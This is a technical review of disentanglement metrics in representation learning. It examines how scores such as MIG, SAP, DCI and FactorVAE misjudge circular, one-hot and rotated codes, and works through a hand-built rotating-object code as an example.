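# Disentanglement metrics for factors with no single latent direction, such as object identity and circular orientation

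## What disentanglement scores compute and where they assume one coordinate per factor

In disentangled representation learning, researchers train a network, called an encoder, to describe data by the separate properties that produced it. The encoder takes an input such as a picture and outputs a vector of numbers, called the code. Each number is a coordinate, or latent dimension. The factors are the properties that vary across the data and that the evaluator knows. A disentanglement score compares codes with factors over many inputs to measure how cleanly the code separates the factors, usually as a number between 0 and 1.

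For example, a dataset might show a mug, a shoe and a toy car at every orientation. Two factors generate the pictures, object identity and orientation. Identity has three values with no natural order. Orientation is an angle, so its values form a loop in which 359 degrees is next to 1 degree.

One good code for this collection has five coordinates. Three form a one-hot code for identity, with a 1 for the object present and 0 for the other two. The remaining two hold the cosine and sine of the angle. The shoe at 90 degrees has the code (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). A shorter code would use two coordinates, with 1, 2 or 3 for the object and the angle in degrees. But that code puts the objects in an order they don't have, and it jumps from 360 back to 0 when an object completes a turn, so two nearly identical pictures get codes far apart.

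Common definitions of disentanglement differ in whether they start from a change in the code or a change in a factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, require that a change in one coordinate correspond to a change in one factor, a definition they call simplistic because it does not allow for correlated factors or hierarchies. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, state the converse intuition that a change in one factor should change one element of the code. The five-coordinate code meets Kim and Mnih's condition but fails the converse, because turning the mug changes both the cosine and the sine.

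Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the scores, keep the two directions apart by name and add a third property:

- Modularity means that each coordinate carries information about at most one factor.
- Compactness, which some papers call completeness, means that as few coordinates as possible carry each factor, ideally one.
- Explicitness means that a simple predictor can read a factor's value from the code.

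The five-coordinate code is modular and explicit but not compact. Carbonneau and colleagues think modularity matters more than compactness in practice, because an angle needs two coordinates to stay continuous and a factor like object type combines simpler properties that nobody can fully list. They also point out that a perfectly modular code that represents every factor must be perfectly compact unless it has more coordinates than factors. Even with equal numbers of coordinates and factors, a perfectly compact code need not be modular, because one coordinate could carry two factors while another carries none.

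### Six scores

Six scores appear often in the literature. Locatello and colleagues implemented all of them in one open library while training more than 14,000 models on eight data sets, and the sample sizes below are theirs. Most of these models are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which pair an encoder with a decoder that rebuilds the input and add a penalty that pulls the encoder's codes towards a simple probability distribution.

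Higgins and colleagues introduced the **BetaVAE score** in 2017 along with a model of the same name. The evaluator picks a factor, such as orientation, and draws two batches of 64 pictures, all with the same orientation but otherwise random. The evaluator pairs the pictures across the batches, takes the absolute difference between their codes in each coordinate, and averages the 64 results. Coordinates that depend only on orientation average to zero. A linear classifier then learns to predict the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

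The BetaVAE score is meant to measure roughly modularity. Its classifier weighs all the coordinates together, so it can identify a factor from two zero differences as well as from one. The axes matter only because the differences are taken along them. Kim and Mnih showed that the classifier can reach 100% when the code has captured all factors but one, because it identifies the missing factor by the absence of zeros for the others. In their example, a model trained on simple 2D shapes used three coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation, but still got a perfect score (they left shape out of the evaluation). Carbonneau and colleagues built an artificial code in which every coordinate was an equal mixture of two factors, and it also got a perfect BetaVAE score.

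**FactorVAE score.** Kim and Mnih's replacement also holds one factor fixed in each batch of pictures. The evaluator encodes the batch, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole data set, and finds the coordinate that varies least within the batch. That coordinate's index and the fixed factor form one vote. After 10,000 votes, the evaluator assigns each coordinate to the factor it was paired with most often. The score is the fraction of new batches in which this assignment correctly identifies the fixed factor.

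For each batch, the FactorVAE procedure selects the coordinate that varies least. When orientation is fixed, the cosine and sine in the five-coordinate code both stop varying, and selecting either one counts as a vote for orientation. So the FactorVAE score, like the BetaVAE score, measures something close to modularity and does not fall when a factor occupies several clean coordinates. It falls when no coordinate's variance drops for one factor in particular.

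**MIG.** Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The mutual information $I(v; z)$ between a factor $v$ and a coordinate $z$ is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other, and the entropy $H(v)$ is the amount needed to pin down $v$ completely. For $M$ factors,

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{I(v_i; z_{(1)}) - I(v_i; z_{(2)})}{H(v_i)},$$

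where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the coordinates with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor $v_i$. In practice the evaluator sorts each coordinate into 20 bins and counts over 10,000 inputs.

The subtraction in MIG builds the assumption of one coordinate per factor into the score. A factor contributes 1 only if one coordinate determines it and every other coordinate is uninformative about it, which is the strictest form of compactness. The cosine and sine of an angle are equally informative about it, so a code that represents the angle perfectly with these two coordinates has a MIG of zero. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) describes most scores as based on the idea that each factor is ideally encoded in precisely one latent variable, and presents MIG as the concise statement of that idea. MIG does not directly measure modularity,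 because one coordinate could encode two factors and the gap for each could still be wide.

The **separated attribute predictability (SAP)** score, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2018, has the same structure but uses prediction instead of information. For each factor, the evaluator tries to predict its value from one coordinate at a time, using linear regression if the factor is continuous and a classifier if it is discrete. The score is the difference in predictive performance between the best and second-best coordinates, averaged over factors. It measures compactness mixed with some explicitness, and taking this difference assumes one coordinate per factor. For continuous factors, SAP also assumes that the coordinate and factor are linearly related. A straight line fits a cosine badly over a full turn because the cosine falls and then rises again.

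Both gaps ignore everything below second place. A factor copied onto two coordinates and a factor copied onto ten get the same zero.

**DCI.** Eastwood and Williams proposed a trio of scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. For each factor $i$ the evaluator trains a predictor on the whole code and extracts from it an importance $R_{ij}$ for every coordinate $j$. Informativeness comes from the predictor's error. The other two come from entropies of the importances, taken in the two directions. For completeness, divide factor $i$'s importances by their sum to get shares $p_{ij}$ over the $d$ coordinates:

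$$C_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij}.$$

For disentanglement, divide coordinate $j$'s importances by their sum to get shares $q_{ij}$ over the $M$ factors:

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_{ij}\log_M q_{ij}.$$

The final completeness score is the unweighted average over factors. The final disentanglement score averages over coordinates, weighting each by its overall importance to the predictors.

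Completeness reaches 1 only when a single coordinate has all the importance for a factor, so its entropy over coordinates assumes one coordinate per factor. Unlike MIG, it declines gradually, and if $m$ coordinates share a factor equally, completeness for that factor is $1 - \log_d m$. The disentanglement score $D$ has no entropy over coordinates, so it can stay at 1 when ten coordinates are important for one factor, provided none of them is important for another. Papers that report a single "DCI" score usually report $D$.

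The choice of predictor affects DCI scores more than one would expect from the formulas. When Carbonneau and colleagues deliberately duplicated coordinates, completeness was still perfect with a lasso, a linear regression that drives unneeded weights to zero, because the lasso discarded the copies. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, completeness fell as it should. In 2022 they recommended the random forest version of DCI as the best all-round choice.

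**Modularity score.** Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), reported modularity and explicitness as separate numbers. For each coordinate $z_j$, find the factor $v_\star$ with which it has the most mutual information, and compute

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i \neq \star} I(v_i; z_j)^2}{(M-1)\, I(v_\star; z_j)^2}.$$

The score is the average of the coordinates' individual scores. With two factors, a coordinate that holds 1 bit about identity and half a bit about orientation scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The formula matches each coordinate to one factor, but several coordinates can match the same factor, so encoding orientation as a cosine–sine pair doesn't lower the score. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the score is too high on codes of pure noise, because dividing by the largest value inflates chance differences between tiny amounts of information.

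Reporting explicitness separately is useful because a single combined score can hide opposing changes. When Ridgeway and Mozer increased the penalty weight in a β-VAE, a VAE in which that weight is adjustable, modularity improved and explicitness got worse, which could have left a combined score unchanged.

### Planes, loops and rotations

MIG, SAP and DCI completeness reach their maximum only when each factor has one coordinate to itself. The BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI disentanglement and Modularity scores do not require that, but they still measure the code one coordinate at a time. Describing what this misses requires four ideas from geometry.

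A *subspace* is a flat set of directions in the code space, such as a line or a plane, and it need not line up with the coordinates. In the five-coordinate code, orientation occupies the plane of the last two coordinates. An arbitrary rotation of the whole code space tilts this plane, so turning the mug generally changes all five numbers. Identity and orientation still occupy separate subspaces at right angles to each other, and one fixed rotation would restore the original code exactly. Carbonneau and colleagues offer this thought experiment and conclude that existing scores would miss the modularity of the rotated code, which they consider a defect in the scores.

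Training on unlabelled data also does not reliably determine where the axes fall. Locatello and colleagues proved that any latent variables with independent coordinates can be transformed in infinitely many ways that mix every coordinate with every other but leave the distribution of the data unchanged. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) gives the simplest case, a standard normal distribution, which looks the same after any rotation and so has no special direction. If factors do align with coordinates, the alignment comes from the architecture or the training objective.

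A *manifold* here is a smooth curve or surface, possibly closed, on which the values of a factor lie. The manifold of orientation is a circle, a one-dimensional curve that needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. A continuous encoder cannot map it to a single axis without giving two orientations the same value. Suppose a coordinate $f$ varies continuously with the angle $\theta$. The difference $f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$ has the opposite sign after half a turn, so it must be zero at some angle, where two opposite views of the mug share a value. An encoder that gives every orientation its own value on one axis must therefore jump somewhere. The values of object identity are separate points with no curve between them, so a single axis can hold them, but only by imposing an order and distances that have no meaning.

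A *group action* is a set of reversible, composable transformations applied to data or to codes. Rotations are the standard example, since a turn of 30 degrees followed by one of 60 makes a turn of 90, and turning back undoes any turn. Rotations can act on pictures by turning the object shown, and on codes by moving the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ around its circle. Swapping one object for another also gives a group action, which exchanges two coordinates in the one-hot part of the code.

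*Equivariance* connects the two sides. An encoder $f$ is equivariant when transforming an input and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it first and then applying the matching transformation:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

Here $g$ might be a 30-degree turn, applied to the picture $x$ on the left side of the equation and to its code on the right. The five-coordinate encoder satisfies this equation for turns of the object, because a turn rotates the plane of the last two coordinates and leaves the one-hot part unchanged. Linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD) is a definition in which each group of transformations acts linearly on its own subspace. It can accept a circular factor because the equation doesn't refer to individual coordinates.

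### The scores in 2026

Papers still routinely score disentanglement by coordinate, even when their models no longer put one factor on each coordinate. In *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) train a VAE that sorts its 15 coordinates into at most six blocks, reasoning that a factor such as colour naturally has several dimensions. They test it on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six factors. One learned block acts only on orientation, and both coordinates of another control wall colour.

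Essalih and colleagues' model has the highest mean DCI disentanglement in their comparison, 0.899, but its MIG is 0.452, below the best baseline's 0.616. They explain that MIG favours a factor concentrated in one coordinate, whereas DCI disentanglement does not require this. That explanation fits these two scores but not SAP, where their model also has the highest mean even though SAP uses the same top-two gap as MIG. Completeness is hard to compare across the models because the baselines have only ten coordinates. By the standard formula, a factor shared equally between two coordinates scores 0.70 in a code of ten and 0.74 in a code of fifteen.

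Papers on newer image generators usually report FactorVAE and DCI scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi et al., 2026) reports 0.931 and 0.710 on a simulated version of MPI3D, a data set of robot-arm pictures, compared with 0.410 and 0.300 for the strongest VAE. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori et al., 2026) also reports MIG in its Shapes3D experiments. Its encoder produces a list of scalars, which further layers expand into vectors that guide the image generator, and the metrics are computed on the scalars. With ten scalars, the full method scores 0.991 on FactorVAE and 0.926 on DCI, but only 0.353 on MIG. Several coordinates per factor, each encoding only that factor, would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't test whether this is the cause.

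Cars3D, with 183 car models seen from 24 directions around the car and four elevations, is the closest dataset to the running example and the one where the scores disagree most. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, report 0.977 on FactorVAE and 0.357 on DCI for the same method. The ten-scalar version of Rasal and colleagues' model gets 0.987 on FactorVAE and 0.527 on DCI, and they observe that the baseline they build on spreads the type of car over several coordinates. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports lower scores, also with a large gap between the two metrics. Adding a sparsity term there raises FactorVAE from 0.708 to 0.752 and DCI from 0.135 to 0.144. The disentanglement part of DCI falls when the coordinates that help predict the car also help predict the viewpoint, so identity needing many coordinates isn't enough to explain the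 low DCI figures. This overlap is a real failure of modularity along the axes, even if some rotation of the code might remove it.

The mismatch between model and score is clearest in robotics. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a latent action model, a network that infers a code for what happened between two consecutive video frames, without any record of the actions taken. They divide the code into four groups of 32 coordinates and train the groups to be independent of each other, without constraining how the coordinates are arranged within each group.

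Yang and colleagues then score the code against seven measured properties of the robot's movement. MIG and DCI ignore the groups and treat the code as 128 separate coordinates. GDLAM's MIG is 0.68, against 0.37 for the best earlier model. This means that, on average, the coordinate with the most information about a property exceeds every other coordinate, including the 31 others in its group, by 68% of the property's entropy. That is evidence of strong compactness, which the grouping was not designed to produce. A group that encoded a rotation as a cosine and a sine would have served its intended purpose but lowered the MIG.

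Yang and colleagues compute their Modularity figure, 0.86 against 0.58, differently, pooling the mutual information within each group before applying the formula. Pooling is a sensible way to score groups, but it complicates the comparison with ungrouped models, each of which they treat as one group spanning the whole code. If they pooled that single group in the same way, it could score well only by being informative about one property of the movement and almost uninformative about the other six, which no useful action code would be.

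## A perfect code for a rotating object, scored by hand

A trained model may get a low score because the model is flawed or because the metric is. A hand-made code removes that doubt because we know everything about it in advance.

In this hypothetical example, 100 objects are each photographed at 64 evenly spaced orientations, giving 6,400 pictures. A noiseless encoder gives each picture a 102-coordinate code, made up of a one-hot code for the object followed by the cosine and sine of the object's angle $\theta$. Both factors can be recovered exactly, no coordinate responds to both, and similar orientations get similar codes. Carbonneau and colleagues ran the orientation half of this exercise on a computer, coding four independent angles as cosines and sines in eight coordinates, and their figures provide a check on the arithmetic below.

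### Why one continuous coordinate cannot hold a full turn

Recall that for a continuous coordinate $f$, the difference between opposite orientations,

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + \pi),$$

reverses its sign after half a turn, because a full turn restores $f$. It is therefore zero at some angle, where two opposite views share a value.

The result for half a turn extends to a turn of any size $\alpha$. The difference $f(\theta + \alpha) - f(\theta)$ averages to zero over the circle, because both terms run through the same values. A continuous function that averages to zero must equal zero somewhere, so for every turn there is some starting orientation from which the turn leaves the coordinate unchanged.

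With only 64 orientations, an encoder could give each one a different number, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. Suppose neighbouring orientations, including the last and the first, never differ by more than $\delta$ on the axis. As the object turns step by step, $g$ changes by at most $2\delta$ per step and must cross zero, so its absolute value is at most $\delta$ just before or just after the crossing. Some pair of opposite views is therefore no further apart than the most widely separated pair of neighbours. With the cosine and sine, opposite views are always 2 apart, compared with 0.098 for neighbours.

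The obvious one-coordinate code is the cut angle, $z = \theta/2\pi$. It rises in steps of 1/64 from 0 to 63/64, then drops back to 0. The two views on either side of the cut are therefore further apart on the axis than any other pair, even though the object rotates only 5.6 degrees between them.

The same obstacle arises when training neural networks. van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, point out that a standard VAE may arrange a periodic factor in a ring, but the penalty that pulls codes towards the centre works against the ring and collapses it if the penalty's weight is high enough. They make the latent variable a point on a circle, which the model converts to ordinary coordinates before decoding. An evaluator could record this variable as one number between 0 and $2\pi$ or as a cosine and a sine. The model would be the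 same either way, but its MIG could be 1 with the single number and 0 with the cosine and sine.

### Orientation

**MIG.** Identifying one of 64 equally likely orientations takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. The cosine supplies 5.03 of these bits because it narrows the orientation to two candidates, $\theta$ and $360° - \theta$, except at 0 and 180 degrees, which it identifies exactly. The sine takes the same set of values equally often, so it also supplies 5.03 bits, and the gap between them, and therefore the MIG score, is zero. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) calls a score of zero too strong a penalty for a factor encoded in just two coordinates.

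**SAP.** Here the evaluator fits a straight line from each coordinate to the raw angle, from 0 to $2\pi$. Treating the angle as continuous, which changes the results only in the third decimal place, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\pi^2}{3}, \quad \operatorname{Var}(\sin\theta) = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, \sin\theta) = -1, \quad \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, \cos\theta) = 0.$$

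The cosine has no linear relation to the angle at all. The sine explains a share

$$R^2 = \frac{(-1)^2}{(\pi^2/3)(1/2)} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

of its variance, and a linear predictor with access to both coordinates does no better. The best prediction is $\pi - 2\sin\theta$, which puts an object at 0 degrees at 180.

The SAP term for orientation is thus 0.61 − 0 = 0.61, but only if the evaluator's zero coincides with the peak of the cosine. If the evaluator's zero moves by an angle $\varphi$, the cosine explains $(6/\pi^2)\sin^2\varphi$ of the variance and the sine explains $(6/\pi^2)\cos^2\varphi$, which always add up to 0.61. The stronger of the two correlations, ignoring sign, ranges from 0.78 when one coordinate explains all of that 0.61 to 0.55 when each explains half, and the gap in explained variance ranges from 0.61 to 0. Carbonneau and colleagues report a SAP of 0.6 for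 their cosines and sines. If they had measured their angles from 45 degrees instead, the same code would have scored about 0.

The perfect code contains all the information about the angle, but its $R^2$ is below 1 because the label is the raw angle. The raw angle is itself a cut code, and no linear function of continuous coordinates can reproduce its jump. If the evaluator uses $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ as the label instead, the perfect code gets $R^2 = 1$, while the cut angle explains 0.61 of the variance of the sine and none of the variance of the cosine, for an average of 0.30. Changing how the evaluator writes the label therefore reverses the ranking of the two codes.

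**DCI.** If a predictor gives the cosine and sine equal importance and ignores everything else, completeness for orientation is $1 - \log 2/\log d$ in a code of $d$ coordinates. That is 0.85 for the full code of 102 coordinates, and it would be 0.64 for a code of seven, with five for identity. Both codes represent orientation identically, so the higher score comes entirely from coordinates that have nothing to do with orientation. For the eight coordinates in Carbonneau and colleagues' test, the formula gives 0.67. Their random forest gave 0.7, and their lasso gave 1.0, the maximum. The covariances above suggest that the lasso scored higher because a linear predictor of the raw angle gains nothing from the cosine, so it puts all its weight on the sine.

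Eastwood and Williams (2018) acknowledged this limitation when they proposed DCI in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, writing that a model with a standard, unwrapped prior cannot be expected to capture a circular factor accurately in one variable. Their experiment used pictures of a teapot that varied in azimuth (its angle around the vertical axis), elevation and three colour values. With the random forest, azimuth had the lowest completeness of the five factors in all four models they tested. In the best model, InfoGAN, azimuth scored 0.59 and the other factors scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

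InfoGAN used three of its ten coordinates for azimuth. Two looked like a scaled sine and cosine, and the third looked like a step function. If the coordinates counted equally, the score would be 0.70 for two and 0.52 for three, so the actual score of 0.59 is about what we would expect from a sine, a cosine and a partly redundant third coordinate. At least 0.30 of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from using two coordinates to represent a circle, if those two count equally.

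The scores closer to modularity do not penalize the encoding of orientation. The cosine and sine carry no information about identity, so both have a Modularity score and a DCI disentanglement of 1.

### Identity

Identifying one of 100 equally likely objects takes $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. A single one-hot coordinate answers only one question, such as whether the object is the mug, and the answer is no for 99 objects out of 100. Its information about identity is

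$$0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} + 0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

All 100 coordinates carry the same 0.08 bits about identity, so the gap is again zero and the whole code has a MIG of 0. Scoring each factor by its best coordinate, without subtracting the second best, would raise orientation from 0 to 0.84 but identity only to 0.012, because the best coordinate supplies just 1.2% of identity's entropy.

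SAP behaves the same way. A classifier given one coordinate recognises the object whose coordinate is 1 and otherwise guesses among the other 99, so it is right 2% of the time. The 100 object coordinates all tie at this score. DCI completeness, with equal importance on 100 of the 102 coordinates, is $1 - \log 100/\log 102 = 0.004$.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) did not run this test on MIG. One of its datasets had three kinds of shape and the other had 50 face identities, but the paper treated both factors as noise and scored only position, size, angles and lighting.

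One-hot codes cause a problem for the FactorVAE score, even though the score doesn't depend on how many coordinates a factor has. Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 pictures and looked for the coordinate with the lowest variance. If the orientation is fixed and the objects are drawn at random, on average about 37 of the 100 objects never appear in a batch ($100 \times 0.99^{100}$), so their coordinates stay at 0. Their variance is zero, like that of the cosine and sine, and the evaluator has to break a tie between about 39 coordinates.

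The score for this same perfect code depends on how the software breaks ties. If it takes the first tied coordinate and the one-hot block comes first, it picks the first coordinate in every vote when identity is fixed and in 37% of the votes when orientation is fixed. The score is then about 0.82. If the cosine and sine come first instead, the score is 1. If the software breaks ties at random, the score is close to 0.5, the same as guessing between the two factors.

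Larger batches solve the problem, because almost every object appears in a batch of 1,000. Kim and Mnih's appendix contains a neater solution, though they didn't propose it for this purpose. For discrete latent variables, they replace the ordinary variance with Gini's version, which depends on how often two draws differ. An evaluator can remove the ties by treating the whole one-hot block as one discrete variable with 100 values and using this version.

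### Shorter codes with higher scores

Another code replaces the 102 coordinates with two, the cut angle and an arbitrary serial number from 1 to 100 for the object. It gets a perfect MIG score even though the angle has a false break and the serial numbers have a meaningless order. Each coordinate determines one factor completely and carries no information about the other, so both gaps are as wide as possible.

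In practice, the usual 20 bins lower these scores. Five serial numbers fall into each bin, which leaves $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ of the 6.64 bits, or a score of 0.65, and the cut angle gets about 0.72. The coarse bins cause both losses. The jump at 0 degrees does not lower the score, because mutual information depends only on which values occur together, not on the distances between them. With exact values instead of bins, an encoder could assign the 64 numbers to the orientations in random order and still get a MIG of 1.

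SAP does depend on order, but it also depends on where the encoder cuts the circle. $R^2$ is 1 if the cut is at the evaluator's zero and 0.02 if it is a quarter turn away, although the code contains the same information in both cases.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, show that a trained model can score well even when it breaks up a circular factor. They trained a β-VAE on pictures of an object that varied in size and in hue, which is circular. The β-VAE scored about the same on modularity as their own method, which arranges prototype images on a lattice that wraps around in hue, and higher on explicitness. But varying the β-VAE coordinate most closely tied to hue covered only an arc of the colour wheel, and the arc depended on the starting picture.

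To show the problem, Gupta and colleagues computed the largest share of hue's entropy that any single coordinate supplied. It was 0.67 for the β-VAE and 0.89 for their method. This statistic detects a circle split between coordinates, but it would not detect a cut in the circle. In the 64-orientation example, the cut angle supplies a share of 1 and the cosine only 0.84, so the cut angle scores higher than the continuous code.

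Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score, from *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, does separate the two. For each value of a factor, the evaluator trains a linear classifier on the whole code to distinguish that value from the others. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it ranks a random picture with the value above a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

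On the circle, a straight line can separate any one of the 64 points from the rest, so the AUC is 1. On a single axis, the classifier can only rank pictures from one end to the other. The AUC is therefore 1 for the two end values but falls to chance level in the middle, and the average over all values is about 0.75. By the same calculation, the serial number scores 0.75 and the one-hot code scores 1.

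An embedding is a common compromise between a serial number and 100 separate coordinates. It places each object at a point in a space of moderate dimension. Suppose the 100 objects occupy different points on the unit sphere in five dimensions, with similar objects close together. With the cosine and sine, the code then has seven coordinates. A new object needs only a new point, whereas a one-hot code would need another coordinate. Ridgeway and Mozer cite this freedom to add classes later as a reason to use embeddings for learning from few examples.

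The embedding gets a MIG of 0 for identity. Without noise, and if no two objects share a value on any axis, each of the five coordinates determines the object by itself, so all five have the same mutual information with identity, 6.64 bits. If the five coordinates are equally important, completeness is $1 - \log 5/\log 7 = 0.17$. A hyperplane can still separate any point on a sphere from the rest, so explicitness is 1.

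Swapping two objects is a linear map in the one-hot code, but normally not in the embedding. This matters for linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD), which requires transformations to act linearly. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) score codes for LSBD in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*. In the one-hot code, swapping the mug with the shoe just exchanges two coordinates. In the embedding, a linear swap would have to leave the other 98 points where they are. Those points normally span all five dimensions, so the only linear map that fixes them all is the identity, which doesn't swap the mug and the shoe.

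The table gives each code's result for its own factor, assuming exact values. SAP uses a decision tree for identity, as in Carbonneau and colleagues' implementation. The cut angle starts at the evaluator's zero. Completeness is computed for a code with 102 coordinates in the cosine–sine and one-hot columns, two in the cut-angle and serial-number columns, and seven in the embedding column.

| Score | Cosine and sine | Cut angle | One-hot identity | Serial number | Embedded identity |
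|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAP | 0 to 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.85 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Explicitness (AUC) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

DCI disentanglement and Modularity are 1 in every column, and so is FactorVAE once the batches are large enough to avoid ties. These scores are correct, since no coordinate mixes the factors, but they don't distinguish a continuous circle from a cut one. MIG and completeness penalise the perfect code only for its lack of compactness. SAP does the same for identity, but its orientation score also depends on the straight-line fit and the position of zero. A linear version of DCI informativeness would wrongly penalise the code for explicitness, because its target is the raw angle.

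### The case for compactness

Compactness is still useful. Ridgeway and Mozer argue against making it part of the definition of disentanglement, but concede that it makes a representation easier to interpret. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, say one benefit of disentanglement is that a human expert may be able to assign meanings to individual dimensions, which is much easier with one coordinate per factor. Chen and colleagues add that if one variable already models a factor reliably, it is unnecessary for the others to carry information about it.

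Researchers often inspect a model by changing one coordinate, holding the rest fixed and looking at the pictures the decoder produces. This works badly for a cosine–sine pair. At 0 degrees the code is (1, 0), and reducing the cosine to 0 gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every orientation and corresponds to no picture in the data. To turn the object, the researcher has to move both coordinates together around the circle, which requires already knowing that they form a pair. With ten coordinates per factor and no labels, finding such groups by eye would be impractical.

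Still, the number of coordinates is only a rough guide to how easy a code is to inspect. The serial number is the shortest possible code, but moving along it steps through the objects in catalogue order, so you learn nothing about them. The one-hot code is fifty times as long as the cosine–sine pair, yet it is easy to read at a glance. Ridgeway and Mozer also warn that forcing a network to find a minimal code can trap training in poor solutions, because it removes the many equivalent good solutions that redundancy allows.

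A better compromise would score groups of coordinates instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a code can be well disentangled despite a low SAP score when several coordinates share a factor, and they suggest computing the score on groups. Chen and colleagues say MIG can be applied to latent variables that are not single numbers. If an evaluator treats the one-hot block as one variable and the cosine–sine pair as another, each contains all the information about its own factor and none about the other, and the perfect code's MIG rises from 0 to 1.

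These suggestions are not yet common practice. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations that combine several types of data, still defines MIG by the two most informative single dimensions. Grouping would correct the perfect code's undeserved 0, but the serial number and the cut angle would still score an undeserved 1, because mutual information ignores distance whether it is computed for groups or for single coordinates.

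## Position and colour, and scores that change when the latent axes rotate

Horizontal and vertical position in a picture are separate factors, neither is circular, and two coordinates can represent them exactly. Position can therefore fit scores that assume one coordinate per factor, such as MIG. But a model can represent position almost perfectly and still get a MIG close to zero, because its two coordinates may run diagonally across the picture.

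### Circles that vary in x and y

Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* while testing a new decoder for VAEs. The usual decoder repeatedly enlarges a small grid of features into an image, without explicit information about each feature's position. The new decoder copies the latent code to every pixel, attaches the pixel's x and y coordinates, and passes the result through a few convolutional layers.

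Their simplest dataset contained 500,000 pictures of a white circle of fixed size, whose x and y positions varied independently over the middle 60% of the frame. They trained 15 replicas of a VAE with each decoder, all with ten latent coordinates. To see what a replica had learned, they encoded a regular grid of positions and plotted the codes on the replica's two most informative coordinates.

With the new decoder, even the replica with the lowest MIG reproduced the grid almost without distortion, but rotated relative to the latent axes. The standard decoder produced highly entangled layouts. Yet MIG was near zero for the rotated grid and higher for one of the entangled layouts.

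A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose x and y are uniform and independent, and the code is the true position turned by an angle $\varphi$ of at most 45 degrees:

$$u = x\cos\varphi + y\sin\varphi, \qquad v = -x\sin\varphi + y\cos\varphi.$$

Once x is known, $u$ can still vary over a range proportional to $\sin\varphi$, and $v$ over a range proportional to $\cos\varphi$. The two coordinates have equally wide distributions overall, so only these leftover ranges affect the gap:

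$$I(x;u) - I(x;v) = \log_2\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\varphi}\ \text{bits}.$$

If the evaluator records 32 positions along each side (5 bits), rotating the latent axes by 10 degrees lowers MIG from 1 to about 0.5. Rotating them by 30 degrees lowers it to about 0.15, and by 45 degrees to 0. The FactorVAE score has the same weakness, as Watters and colleagues note. At 45 degrees, holding either x or y fixed reduces the variance of both latent coordinates equally, so neither coordinate identifies the fixed factor.

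Watters and colleagues make two criticisms of MIG. First, it depends on the basis the evaluator chose for the factors. In their example, an evaluator can describe colour by red, green and blue (RGB) or by hue, saturation and brightness (HSV). A model with one coordinate for hue and another for brightness would score well against HSV labels and badly against RGB labels, and nothing in the images determines which labels are right.

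Position has the same ambiguity. Galperin and Köthe distinguish two meanings of disentanglement. One is that the coordinates are statistically independent, and the other is that changing them has perpendicular effects. They show that neither implies the other. Polar coordinates, which give a point's distance from the centre and its direction, satisfy both, so by these criteria they describe position as well as x and y do, even though one of them is an angle.

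The second complaint is that MIG doesn't penalise folds in the code if they line up with the factors. For example, a coordinate might rise as the circle moves from the left edge to the middle, then fall as it continues to the right edge. Strictly, this fold loses one bit of information about x, because each value now fits two positions. With 32 positions, the term for x falls from 1 to 0.8, or to 0.6 if another coordinate records which half the circle is in. Both scores are still higher than the score for a perfect plane rotated by 10 degrees.

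MIG can also rise when a model loses information. On coloured shapes with eight factors, deepening the new decoder raised MIG from 0.076 to 0.173, while the average number of coordinates in use fell from 8.3 to 5.7. The deeper models had dropped some factors, usually starting with colour.

### Which rotations do harm

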